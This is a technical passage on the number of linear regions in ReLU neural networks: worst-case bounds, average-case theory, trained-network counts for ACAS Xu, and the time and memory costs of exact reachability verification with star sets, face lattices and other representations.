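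Their construction treats the last hidden layer differently from the others. In each earlier layer of width $n$, it divides the neurons into $d$ groups of $p = \lfloor n/d \rfloor$ and leaves any remainder unused. Each group looks at one coordinate and computes a zigzag with $p$ slopes. On the unit interval, up to a change of scale, the zigzag is

$$p\max(0,x) - 2p\max(0,x-\tfrac1p) + 2p\max(0,x-\tfrac2p) - \cdots,$$

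which for $p = 2$ is the tent map. Together the $d$ zigzags divide the unit cube into a grid of $p^d$ small cubes and stretch each of them over the whole unit cube. The next layer does the same, so every small cube acquires its own grid of $p^d$ smaller ones. The last hidden layer does no folding. Its hyperplanes cut the unit cube in general position, and the earlier folds copy the result into every small cube. Multiplying the factors gives the lower bound

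$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j},$$

valid when every layer has at least $d$ neurons. Two layers of four neurons on two inputs can therefore have $2^2 \times 11 = 44$ regions, while one layer of eight can have at most 37.

*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) writes the construction out as an explicit network and concludes, as is usual, that the number of regions grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Serra and colleagues raised the bound with their zigzag, which replaces $\lfloor n_l/d \rfloor$ with $\lfloor n_l/d \rfloor + 1$. Their version requires every layer to have at least $3d$ neurons.

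Montúfar and colleagues show that such networks do not need perfectly tuned weights. Each linear region has positive volume, so a small enough change in the weights destroys none of them. Random weights therefore have a positive chance of producing at least as many regions, though the chance may be tiny.

### Upper bounds and the bottleneck effect

For an upper bound, take any region that the first $l-1$ layers produce. Inside it, the $n_l$ neurons of the next layer cut along flat hyperplanes, so they divide it into at most $\sum_{j \le d} \binom{n_l}{j}$ parts. Multiplying over the layers bounds the total. Montúfar published a slightly sharper version in 2017:

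$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{j=0}^{d_l} \binom{n_l}{j}, \qquad d_l = \min(d, n_1, \dots, n_l).$$

The minimum appears because a narrow layer limits the directions in which later layers can cut. Suppose an early layer has only two neurons. Every later layer then depends on the input only through those two neurons' outputs. Within any region, the later hyperplanes therefore all have normal vectors in one two-dimensional plane, so they create no more cells than the same number of lines in a plane could. If the early layer has a single neuron, all later boundaries within a region are parallel. Widening the later layers does not restore the lost directions, because those layers depend on the input only through the narrow layer's output.

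Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect, and it makes the position of a narrow layer matter a great deal. Take five inputs and six layers of 50, and reduce one layer to two neurons. If it is the last layer, the upper bound is $3.0 \times 10^{32}$. If it is the first, the bound is $3.4 \times 10^{15}$. (Moving neurons towards the input does not always raise the bound, however. With four inputs, widths 3, 2, 1 give 47 and widths 4, 1, 1 give 46.)

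Even a wide layer can act as a bottleneck on some of its regions. Where only $k$ of its neurons are on, its output has at most $k$ dimensions, because the other coordinates are all zero. Serra and colleagues refine the product bound by keeping track of this. A layer of $n_l$ neurons has $\binom{n_l}{j}$ patterns with exactly $j$ neurons off, and each leaves an output of at most $n_l - j$ dimensions for later layers to cut. Let $B_l(k)$ be their limit on the number of parts into which layers $l$ to $L$ can cut a region whose image, just before layer $l$, has $k$ dimensions. In the worst case the patterns that occur are those with the fewest neurons off, so

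$$B_l(k) = \sum_{j \le \min(k,\,n_l)} \binom{n_l}{j}\, B_{l+1}\big(\min(k,\, n_l - j)\big), \qquad B_{L+1} = 1,$$

and the whole network has at most $B_1(d)$ regions.

In a network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons, the first layer makes four regions. In the region where both neurons are on, the image is two-dimensional, and the second layer's two lines cut it into at most four parts. In the two regions where only one neuron is on, the image lies on a line, and two points cut it into at most three parts. In the region where both are off, the image is a single point. The total is therefore at most $4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11$, while the product bound is 16. The first two layers of an example network in the paper reach 11 regions. A third layer of two neurons brings that network to 20 regions, while the refined bound is 30.

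When every layer has at least $2d$ neurons, $n_l - j$ never falls below $d$, so the refined bound equals the plain product. This is the case for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and layers of 50 neurons. The refinement matters for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers.

Later work has tightened these limits only a little. Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, rewrote the known bounds as products of matrices, which makes the behaviour of very deep networks easier to calculate. Hinz then improved the bounds slightly and explained why a layer-by-layer bound cannot be exact. Such a bound assumes that each layer splits every existing region into as many pieces as possible, but a layer has only one set of weights, and the weights that split one region into the most pieces usually don't do the same for another.

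### The limits for ACAS Xu

An ACAS Xu layer of 50 neurons can cut a five-dimensional region into at most

$$1 + 50 + 1225 + 19{,}600 + 230{,}300 + 2{,}118{,}760 = 2{,}369{,}936$$

parts. The upper bound for six layers is the sixth power of this number, about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$. For the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues, $\lfloor 50/5 \rfloor = 10$, so each of the first five layers contributes $10^5$ and the last contributes 2,369,936. The product is $2.4 \times 10^{31}$. The version by Serra and colleagues replaces 10 with 11 and gives $2.6 \times 10^{32}$.

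The upper bounds apply to the number of activation regions and the lower bounds to the number of linear regions. A network never has more linear regions than activation regions, so the maximum number of pieces lies between these bounds. Restricting the inputs to a small box does not lower the maximum, because the regions of the folding construction all fit in a cube that we can shrink and move into any full-dimensional input set.

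The same formulas show what happens when 300 neurons on five inputs form fewer or more layers. The lower bounds for two or more layers are those of Serra and colleagues:

| Hidden layers | Some network has at least | No network has more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 300 | $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 2 layers of 150 | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 3 layers of 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
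| 6 layers of 50 | $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 12 layers of 25 | $4.3 \times 10^{47}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{58}$ |

Depth matters more than the number of neurons here. Even so, the six-layer maximum is a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ (about $2.0 \times 10^{90}$) activation patterns. At most one pattern in $10^{52}$ is geometrically possible.

The two bounds for six layers differ by a factor of about 700,000, and nobody has closed the gap. Hinz and van de Geer note that for a fixed number of inputs $d$ and layers $L$, the ratio between the bounds stays below a constant however wide the layers become. The gap therefore does not affect the growth rate, and the maximum grows like $n^{dL}$ when every layer has width $n$.

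The exponent contains the number of inputs as well as the depth, so fixing some inputs lowers the upper bound. If only two of the five inputs vary, the bound drops from $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ to $4.3 \times 10^{18}$. If only one varies, it is $51^6$, about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$. The bound depends on the dimension of the input set, which may be much smaller than the number of inputs, as when only a few pixels of an image change.

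Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, the regions of a network with $d$ inputs have at most $2d$ facets on average, whatever the network's width and depth. With five inputs, the average is at most ten. So even when the number of regions grows rapidly, the average region still has a short description once redundant inequalities are removed.

### When depth does not help

The advantage of depth depends on having few inputs. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, one layer can produce all $2^N$ pieces, as with the box that splits into $2^n$ smaller boxes, but several layers cannot. Serra and colleagues prove that, for layers of equal width, the ratio of the deep network's maximum to the shallow network's tends to zero as layers are added.

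For two hidden layers, a weaker condition is enough. If the network has at least as many inputs as neurons in either layer, it can have no more regions than a single layer containing all the neurons. A network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons only just meets this condition, and it can have at most 11 regions, the same maximum as one layer of four neurons.

If a network had 300 inputs instead of five, one layer of 300 neurons could produce all $2^{300}$ regions. Six layers of 50 could produce at most about 16% of that, which is still more than $10^{89}$, and the folding construction gives a six-layer network with at least $2^{192}$ regions, about $6 \times 10^{57}$. Making a network with many inputs shallower therefore does not prevent a huge number of regions in the worst case.

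Depth also looks less powerful if we count parameters (weights and biases) instead of neurons. Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, derive the growth rate for fully connected ReLU networks with at most $\Lambda$ parameters. For fixed $d$ and $L$, the maximum number of regions grows like

$$\Lambda^{d \lceil L/2 \rceil},$$

where $\lceil L/2 \rceil$ is $L/2$ rounded up. One hidden layer and two hidden layers have the same exponent. The reason is that two neighbouring layers of widths $n_1$ and $n_2$ need $n_1 n_2$ weights between them. With two layers the regions grow like $(n_1 n_2)^d$, which is about $\Lambda^d$, and one layer achieves that growth by spending all its parameters on width. A third layer does help. We can keep the middle layer at a fixed width and let both outer layers grow in proportion to $\Lambda$, which gives $\Lambda^{2d}$.

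### Counting formulas instead of regions

A network may use the same affine formula on several regions, as the six-neuron example of Stargalla and colleagues did with $-y$. In *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, Zanotti (2025) proves that a continuous function of $d$ variables with $m$ different affine formulas can always be divided into on the order of $m^{d+1}$ convex pieces. The best earlier exponent was $2d$, so for five inputs the exponent falls from 10 to 6.

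The proof uses hyperplane counting again. The graph of each formula is a hyperplane in $d+1$ dimensions. The other $m-1$ hyperplanes cut it into at most $\sum_{j \le d} \binom{m-1}{j}$ patches, and the graph of the function consists of some of these patches. So the function needs at most $m \sum_{j \le d} \binom{m-1}{j}$ convex pieces. For the six-neuron example, with its three formulas and two inputs, this bound is 12, and the network has five regions with nonzero area. Zanotti also constructs functions whose number of pieces comes close to $m^{d+1}$, so the exponent cannot be lowered much.

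This bound applies to the function and does not depend on the width or depth of a network that computes it. But it does limit how much a program could save by storing formulas instead of regions. A network with five inputs and $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ linear regions must use at least about 560,000 different formulas, so in principle the list of formulas could be far shorter than the list of regions. An exact reachability program would still need to record which inputs each formula applies to, which means describing the regions after all.

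## How many pieces trained networks actually have

A network the size of ACAS Xu can have more than $10^{32}$ pieces, but only if its weights fold the input space very precisely. Trained networks have far fewer pieces, with published counts for ACAS Xu networks ranging from a few hundred to hundreds of millions, depending on the network and the input set.

### Six definitions of a region

Stargalla and colleagues compared 22 papers to arrive at their six definitions of a linear region. Depending on the definition, their six-neuron network has between three and seven regions:

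| Name | What counts as one region | Regions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if it has full dimension (here, nonzero area) | 5 |
| Convex region | One cell of the smallest division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face and have one formula each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected open set with one formula | 3 |
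| Closed connected region | A largest possible connected closed set of full dimension with one formula | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with one formula, connected or not | 3 |

Going down the table, the count never rises. In the example, leaving out the two half-lines reduces the count from seven regions to five. Three of those five have the formula $-y$. Merging two of them into a convex set leaves four regions, and merging all three leaves three.

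The last three definitions agree here but not in general. The function $\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1) + \max(0,x-2)$ is zero up to $x=0$, rises to 1 at $x=1$, falls back to zero at $x=2$ and stays there. It has four connected regions but only three affine regions, because the two flat stretches share a formula. Two areas that have the same formula and touch only at a corner count as two open connected regions but one closed connected region.

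The reachability tool of Bak and colleagues enumerates the proper activation regions within the input set. There can be far more of these regions than distinct formulas for the output. If all of a network's output weights are zero, its output is constant, yet the tool still splits the input set at every unstable neuron. Such cases are unusual in trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for almost all weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are usually similar. One exception is where a whole layer is off, because many activation regions then share one constant output.

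### Why nobody can simply calculate the number

For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, such as counting the variable settings that make a logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class, so a fast algorithm that works for every such network is very unlikely.

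The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, counting the cells that a given list of hyperplanes through the origin creates. For a fixed point inside one cell, each hyperplane gets a ReLU neuron that is on at that point, and the network adds up the neurons' outputs. This network computes a different formula on every cell, so all six definitions give the number of cells.

This is compatible with the exact formula for one-layer networks, $\sum_{j \le d} \binom{n}{j}$, which requires hyperplanes in general position. In the hard cases, the hyperplanes meet in special ways and the number of inputs grows with the size of the problem. With five inputs, a program can list all the regions of a one-layer network in time polynomial in the width.

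Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes (the last four in the table). The proof converts a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise has a small bump near each solution. For networks with $n$ inputs and three or more hidden layers, even estimating the number of regions to within a factor of $2^n$ is NP-hard. A similar but somewhat weaker result holds for two hidden layers.

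These approximation results do not cover activation regions, which matter for reachability. The proof does not carry over because a network that computes zero everywhere can still have many activation regions, so the question is open for them. Testing all $2^N$ patterns and keeping a running total takes little memory but far too long, so in practice people count the regions by enumerating them.

### The average over random weights

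The number of pieces is easier to predict for a typical network than for a particular one. Consider a network with one input, and write a neuron's pre-activation as $z(x) - t$, where the threshold $t$ is the negative of its bias. The neuron switches wherever $z(x) = t$. If $t$ is random with probability density $\rho$, the expected number of switches in an interval $I$ is

$$\int_I |z'(x)|\,\rho(z(x))\,dx .$$

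The expected number of times a neuron switches depends on how steep $z$ is and how likely the threshold is to lie at the levels $z$ passes through. If the average slope is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$ and the threshold's probability density is at most $C_{\text{bias}}$, the neuron switches at most $C_{\text{grad}}\,C_{\text{bias}}\,|I|$ times on average over the interval $I$. This limits the breakpoints each neuron adds. The contributions of $N$ neurons add up, whereas in the worst case the contributions of the layers multiply.

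Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the segment. Their paper on activation patterns extends this to $d$ inputs. For a cube $\mathcal{C}$ in the input space and $N \ge d$ neurons, Hanin and Rolnick prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of activation regions in } \mathcal{C}]}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{C})} \le \frac{(TN)^d}{d!}.$$

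The power $d$ comes from counting the corners of the regions. In general position, the boundaries of $d$ neurons meet at each corner. There are about $N^d/d!$ ways to choose $d$ neurons, and each choice produces a limited number of corners per unit volume, for the same reason that one neuron produces a limited number of breakpoints on a line.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The weights are random and have a probability density, and no two connections share a weight. This excludes convolutional networks.
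- The biases remain random even when all the weights are known, and their joint density for any $k$ neurons is at most $C_{\text{bias}}^k$.
- The gradient of every neuron has bounded size on average. More precisely, the mean of its $m$-th power is at most $C_{\text{grad}}^m$ for every $m$.
- The cube is larger than some minimum size.

The constant $T$ depends only on $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$, so depth can affect the bound only through them. For the tent map, $C_{\text{grad}}$ is about $2^L$, so the bound allows exponentially many pieces. Standard random initialisation scales the weights to keep gradients about the same size from layer to layer. In wide networks, $C_{\text{grad}}$ then depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, which is only 0.12 for six layers of 50 neurons. Networks for which this sum is large are numerically unstable and hard to train.

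A network could also have many pieces without steep gradients if a neuron's pre-activation went up and down many times within a small range that contained its threshold, but a random threshold rarely falls in such a range. Hanin and Rolnick show how fragile these arrangements are with a sawtooth function that has $2^n$ teeth and needs only $3n+4$ neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases removes most of its structure. A small enough change does preserve every region, as Montúfar and colleagues said, but for a network with very many regions the change must be tiny.

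Hanin and Rolnick expect an average of at most about $N^d/d!$ regions over the whole input space, the same as for a single layer. This estimate is a heuristic supported by experiments, not a theorem. For $N = 300$ neurons and $d = 5$ inputs, it gives $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ regions, about 22 orders of magnitude below the lower bound on the maximum for a six-layer network.

The result has two limitations. It concerns an average, and the authors believe depth increases the variation around it, so a particular deep network may have many more regions. Also, when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, the bound is $2^N$, the same as the trivial bound. The theory is therefore of little use for an image classifier whose pixels can all vary.

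### Does training increase the number?

The theorem does not guarantee that $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$ stay bounded as training changes the weights, so this has to be tested by experiment. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the number of regions was almost equal to the number of neurons. It dipped slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small constant factor of its initial value throughout 20 passes through the data. By then the networks classified 95–98% of test images correctly.

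In two-dimensional slices, Hanin and Rolnick found about $N^2/2$ regions at the start of training, and the number again changed little during training. It also stayed comparable when they trained on random or corrupted labels, where extra regions should help. These experiments are good evidence for one- and two-dimensional slices, but they do not establish how many regions the same networks have in the full 784-dimensional input space.

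More recent work looks at where the regions are. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, start from one particular set of weights, such as those of a trained network, and add a little random noise to the biases. They then measure the average density of region boundaries around the data. Their formula for this "local complexity" is approximately

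$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\;\mathbf{1}_i(x)\,\big],$$

where the sum is over neurons, $x$ is a random data point, and $\mathbf{1}_i(x)$ is 1 if neuron $i$ can affect the output at $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is the same product of slope and density as in the calculation for a line, so we can evaluate it for a trained network instead of assuming that the constants stay bounded. It measures the area of the boundaries per unit volume, which is related to the number of regions but not equal to it.

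Patel and Montúfar prove that networks which learn low-dimensional features have lower local complexity. This resembles the bottleneck effect of a narrow layer, except that training creates the bottleneck. They also reproduce an earlier finding that the number of regions near the training data drops markedly late in training. So networks trained for a long time may have fewer regions near their data than random networks do, though not necessarily on input sets far from the data.

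A low count can also be a sign of failed training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) enumerated all regions of small networks within a bounded domain in *Expressivity Saturation*, and made the task harder by using random labels and more training examples. Networks trained on the harder tasks had markedly fewer regions. In the hardest cases, this drop often coincided with a failure to separate the classes. Hanin and Rolnick saw no such drop on random labels, so the effect seems to depend on the network and the training procedure. Neither group found that difficult tasks push the number of regions towards the theoretical maximum.

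### Counts for ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks allow a more direct check because several programs have enumerated their pieces exactly. A label such as 3-3 gives the two settings that select a network, with the previous advisory first. The third column below gives the input set's volume as a fraction of the full input space, calculated from the input bounds in *Reluplex*.

| Input set | Network | Share of the input space | Pieces |
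|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3: intruder straight ahead and closing in, both aircraft fast | one network | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 421 |
| Property 9: intruder 2000–7000 feet away, nearly opposite headings, both aircraft slow | 3-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 338,600 |
| Property 2: intruder at least 55,948 feet away and much slower | 4-2 | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 484,555 |
| Property 7: all inputs | 1-9 | 1 | hundreds of millions before the search stopped |

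Tran and colleagues obtained the first count with star sets, and the other three come from Bak and colleagues. Their search for Property 7 ended when it found a violation, so the full number of pieces is higher. Even so, hundreds of millions is much closer to the average-case heuristic of $2 \times 10^{10}$ than to the worst case of $10^{32}$.

A fifth count, 39,835 regions for ACAS Xu, comes from *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a tool that checks the stability of control systems one region at a time. They use the open connected definition of a region, but their algorithm identifies each region by its activation pattern, so the figure is comparable with the path counts. Their results table does not name the input domain or which of the 45 networks they used. The figure cannot be the total for a typical ACAS Xu network over all inputs, because the search for Property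 7 passed through thousands of times as many regions.

### What predicts the number of pieces

Yarbrough and colleagues also counted the regions of other networks, each within a bounded domain. The table compares the region counts of six of their networks with the heuristic $N^d/d!$. It omits two networks they trained as stability certificates, because the first-layer boundaries of those networks all pass through the origin.

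| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions found | $N^d/d!$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 640 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1064 | 280,217 | 566,048 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 18,432 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ |

Network size alone is a poor guide to the number of regions. L-Index has 13 times as many neurons as Stanford Bunny but fewer than a hundredth as many regions, because it has one input instead of three. For networks with up to three inputs, the heuristic is within a factor of three of the actual count. Stanford Bunny has more regions than the heuristic predicts, and more than the 18,473 that a single layer of 48 neurons could produce, so trained networks can keep some of the extra regions that depth makes possible.

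**Size of the input set.** The heuristic is far too high for five or more inputs, and a likely reason is that it counts regions over the whole input space, while the domain is bounded. For a cube of side $s$, the theorem's bound is $(TNs)^d/d!$, so halving the side divides the bound by 32 with five inputs and by 256 with eight. The formula doesn't apply to very small cubes, but those may contain hardly any boundaries. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments, the average distance from a random point to the nearest boundary stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training. An input set much smaller than that distance will often lie inside a single region.

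For a given network, enlarging the input set never reduces the number of pieces, but volume is an unreliable guide to that number when comparing sets in different places. The input sets of Properties 3 and 9 have almost the same volume, and if $2 \times 10^{10}$ regions were spread evenly over the input space, each set would contain about 500 or 600. Property 3 actually has 421, and Property 9 has more than 800 times as many. The comparison is rough because the boxes have different shapes and the networks may differ, but it suggests that boundaries are much denser in some parts of the input space than in others.

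The number of unstable neurons depends on the size and location of the input set and on the trained weights. A neuron that stays stable over the input set never cuts the set, so it adds no pieces. The formulas for the number of pieces therefore still hold if we count only the unstable neurons in each layer.

If only 18 of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network are unstable, three in each layer, they can create at most $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ pieces. If their boundaries behaved like 18 hyperplanes in general position in five dimensions, they would create at most 12,616. Because $n$ unstable neurons can create at most $2^n$ pieces, the 338,600 pieces observed for Property 9 require at least 19 unstable neurons, and the 421 observed for Property 3 require at least nine.

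Unstable neurons also explain why exact enumeration sometimes works on large networks. Bak and colleagues' tool succeeded on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the permitted change to the image was small enough. For larger changes, there were quickly too many paths to enumerate.

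## What the pieces cost in time and memory

The time needed to compute an exact reachable set is the number of pieces multiplied by the average time per piece. The network and the input set determine the number of pieces, while the time per piece depends on how the program stores its sets and how much work it repeats. Bak and colleagues timed two programs on the same laptop for the 338,600 pieces of ACAS Xu Property 9. NNV took 12,576 seconds, or 37 milliseconds per piece. Their own tool took 88 seconds, or 0.26 milliseconds per piece, partly because it solves far fewer LPs.

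Using less time or memory per piece doesn't stop the number of pieces from growing exponentially. If every additional unstable neuron doubles the number of pieces, a program that is 143 times faster can handle only about seven more such neurons in the same time.

### Four ways to store a piece

A path through an ACAS Xu network involves seven affine maps, one per layer, and 300 tests of whether a neuron is stable. Each unstable neuron also requires a cut. How much time and memory these operations take depends on whether the program stores a piece as inequalities, vertices, a face lattice or a star set.

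With a list of inequalities, cuts are easy and the hard operation is the affine map. The image of $\{x : Cx \le d\}$ under $y = Wx + b$ contains every $y$ for which some $x$ satisfies both conditions. If $W$ is invertible, substituting $x = W^{-1}(y - b)$ gives

$$C W^{-1} y \le d + C W^{-1} b,$$

which has as many inequalities as before. But many maps in a ReLU network have no inverse, because layers differ in width and switching a neuron off sets a coordinate to zero. For maps without an inverse, *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) gives a cost that is exponential in the dimension.

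In that case the program has to eliminate $x$ from the combined system, which means projecting a polytope onto fewer coordinates. The classic method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes one variable $t$ at a time. Each inequality gives a lower bound on $t$, an upper bound on $t$, or neither. A suitable $t$ exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so the method replaces the bounds on $t$ with one new inequality for each pair of a lower and an upper bound. If half of $p$ inequalities give lower bounds and half give upper bounds, the result has $p^2/4$ inequalities. Starting from 20 inequalities, three eliminations can give 100, then 2,500, then 1,562,500.

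*A Novel Reduction Method for Star Sets and Its Application* (Vkhkryan, 2024) reports this growth in practice when eliminating variables from star-set predicates to shorten the sets. For one drone-control network, the first elimination turned 69 inequalities into 509, the second raised that to 53,869, and the third ran out of memory. A more efficient variant still turned 49 inequalities from an ACAS Xu network into 54,163 after eliminating four variables.

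Many of the new inequalities are redundant, but deleting them does not always help. Consider the set where $|x_1| + \dots + |x_n| \le 1$. It has $2^n$ facets, one for each choice of signs, and none of the corresponding inequalities is redundant. The same set is the projection of a polytope with only $2n + 1$ inequalities,

$$-t_i \le x_i \le t_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, n), \qquad t_1 + \dots + t_n \le 1.$$

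For $n = 50$, eliminating the $t_i$ turns 101 inequalities into about $10^{15}$.

A list of vertices has the opposite strengths. Affine maps are easy, and the program can find a neuron's range without an LP by evaluating the pre-activation at every vertex and taking the smallest and largest values. The set is empty only if the list is empty. However, the list can be very long. A $d$-dimensional cube has only $2d$ facets, one for each limit of each coordinate, but it has $2^d$ vertices, one for each way to set all $d$ coordinates to their limits. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the input box has 10 facets and 32 vertices. With 784 pixels, it has 1568 facets and about $10^{236}$ vertices.

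Cutting is also awkward, because the new vertices lie where the hyperplane crosses the edges, and a plain list of vertices does not record which pairs share an edge. Suppose a hyperplane cuts a five-dimensional cube halfway between two opposite facets. Each side has 16 vertices, which gives 256 pairs across the cut, but only 16 of them are edges. The program has to discard the other 240 crossing points or convert the vertices to inequalities and back. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) notes that the poor scaling of vertex descriptions often limits analysis to systems with few variables.

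Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, solve the edge problem by storing every face of the polytope, from vertices and edges up to facets, together with a record of which faces contain which. This structure is the face lattice. A tetrahedron's lattice has four vertices, six edges, four triangles and the tetrahedron itself. An affine map moves the vertices and leaves the rest of the lattice alone. To cut the polytope, the program does the following:

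1. It evaluates the neuron's pre-activation at each vertex. If the signs are not mixed, there is nothing to cut.
2. If they are mixed, it places a new vertex on every edge that has one positive and one negative end.
3. It works upwards through the lattice. Each face that the hyperplane crosses produces a new face of one dimension less, so a crossed triangle produces an edge.
4. It copies the containment relations from the old faces to the new ones and divides the lattice into a positive and a negative half.

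The face lattice replaces the LPs with a few multiplications per vertex, but it takes more space than a list of vertices. A $d$-dimensional cube has $3^d$ faces, counting the cube itself, because each coordinate can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or free. With five inputs the cube has 243 faces, which is manageable, but with 784 it has about $10^{374}$. Pieces of an ACAS Xu network should usually be small enough for this, since the regions of a five-input network have at most ten facets on average, and a five-dimensional polytope with ten facets has at most 42 vertices.

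Star sets avoid the heavy computation of an affine map by skipping the projection. The program updates only the map $c + G\alpha$ and never calculates the inequalities that describe the image. Yang and colleagues use the same idea, keeping each face lattice in the input space and storing the map with it.

| Description | Affine map | Cut | Emptiness and range tests | Size of a $d$-dimensional box |
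|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | Easy if invertible, otherwise a projection that can multiply the inequalities | Add one row | LPs | $2d$ inequalities |
| Vertices | Move each vertex | Find new vertices without knowing the edges | Evaluate each vertex | $2^d$ vertices |
| Face lattice | Move each vertex | Build new faces from the signs of the vertices | Evaluate each vertex | $3^d$ faces |
| Star set | Multiply the centre and basis by a matrix | Add one row | LPs | $2d$ inequalities, a centre and $d$ basis vectors |

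### The linear programs that remain

Star sets make the seven affine maps quick to compute, but the 300 stability tests still require LPs. Finding both ends of every neuron's range takes up to 600 LPs per path, although paths that share their early layers also share the tests in those layers. Checking a finished piece against the unsafe set takes only one more LP. In Tran and colleagues' 2019 experiments, constructing the reachable set took about 95% of the running time on average, and the safety check took the rest.

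The LPs also get slower as the computation proceeds, because each one includes the inequalities from all earlier cuts on its path, up to 310 in total for ACAS Xu. Most of these are probably redundant, since the pieces have at most ten facets on average, but finding the redundant ones requires solving more LPs.

Image networks have far more neurons. Tran and colleagues give the example of a layer that takes in a $224 \times 224 \times 32$ array, or 1.6 million values. They estimate that finding the range of every value would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per LP. Their program avoids this by first computing rough ranges without LPs, then solving LPs only for the values that are still undecided. On VGG19, a large image classifier, the ReLU and max-pooling layers still took most of the time. The convolutions took little, although they account for most of the arithmetic in an ordinary run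 of the network.

The input set in that experiment was only a line segment between two images, so its star set had a single unknown. Even so, doubling the segment's length increased the time of one exact run from 234 to 1770 seconds. The paper concludes that the size of the input set affects running time more than any other factor.

Keeping a single approximate set instead of many exact ones still leaves LPs to solve. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) uses an approximate star method that solves two LPs per neuron to get tight bounds. The choice of LP solver therefore matters. Bak's tool, nnenum, originally used the free solver GLPK, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that his team added an option to use Gurobi, a commercial solver that is probably faster.

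These solvers round their numbers, so they could give the wrong sign to a neuron whose range ends very close to zero. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors, mostly because they had no fast LP solver that rounded in the safe direction. Exact fractions avoid the problem but can become enormous. Vkhkryan used them on a thermostat controller with only 20 hidden neurons, and eliminating one variable produced a 309-digit number, which was too large for GLPK.

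### Memory

The inequalities take up most of the memory in an ACAS Xu star set. Each one has five coefficients and a bound, stored as six 8-byte numbers, for a total of 48 bytes. A star set with the maximum of 310 inequalities therefore takes about 15 kB. At the output, the centre and basis add only 240 bytes. Keeping all 338,600 pieces of Property 9 in memory at once could take about 5 GB.

This is an upper estimate because it assumes that all 300 neurons cut every piece. We can get a lower estimate by counting splits. A binary tree with 338,600 leaves averages at least 18.4 splits per path. Adding the 10 inequalities of the input box gives an average of at least 28 inequalities per piece, or about 0.5 GB in total. Actual memory use is between the two estimates, plus whatever the program uses for bookkeeping.

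An ordinary computer can hold 5 GB, so memory is not the main obstacle for Property 9. It would be for Property 7, which has at least hundreds of millions of pieces. By the same calculation, each hundred million pieces would take about 0.2 to 1.5 TB.

A program needs this much memory only if it stores all the pieces at once. The layer-by-layer method does, because it passes every piece through one layer before starting the next. A program that follows one path to the end before returning to the others stores far fewer pieces at a time.

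More inputs make each piece larger because every inequality needs more coefficients and the input box needs more inequalities. With 784 pixels, one inequality takes about 6.3 kB and the box has 1568 of them, so a star set stored in full takes nearly 10 MB before any cut, compared with 480 bytes for ACAS Xu. A machine with 384 GB could hold fewer than 40,000 of the larger star sets. Storing the limits of the box separately would save most of this space, but each cut would still add 6.3 kB.

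This helps explain a 2019 result that looks odd if we only count neurons. Tran and colleagues tried to find how much every pixel of a handwritten digit could change without affecting a network's answer. Their smallest network had 140 neurons in five hidden layers, less than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. The exact method proved it robust to changes of up to 0.0058 in the normalised pixel values, but larger changes produced so many sets that the computation ran out of memory. On the other four networks, which had between 250 and 4000 neurons, the method exceeded its one-hour limit.

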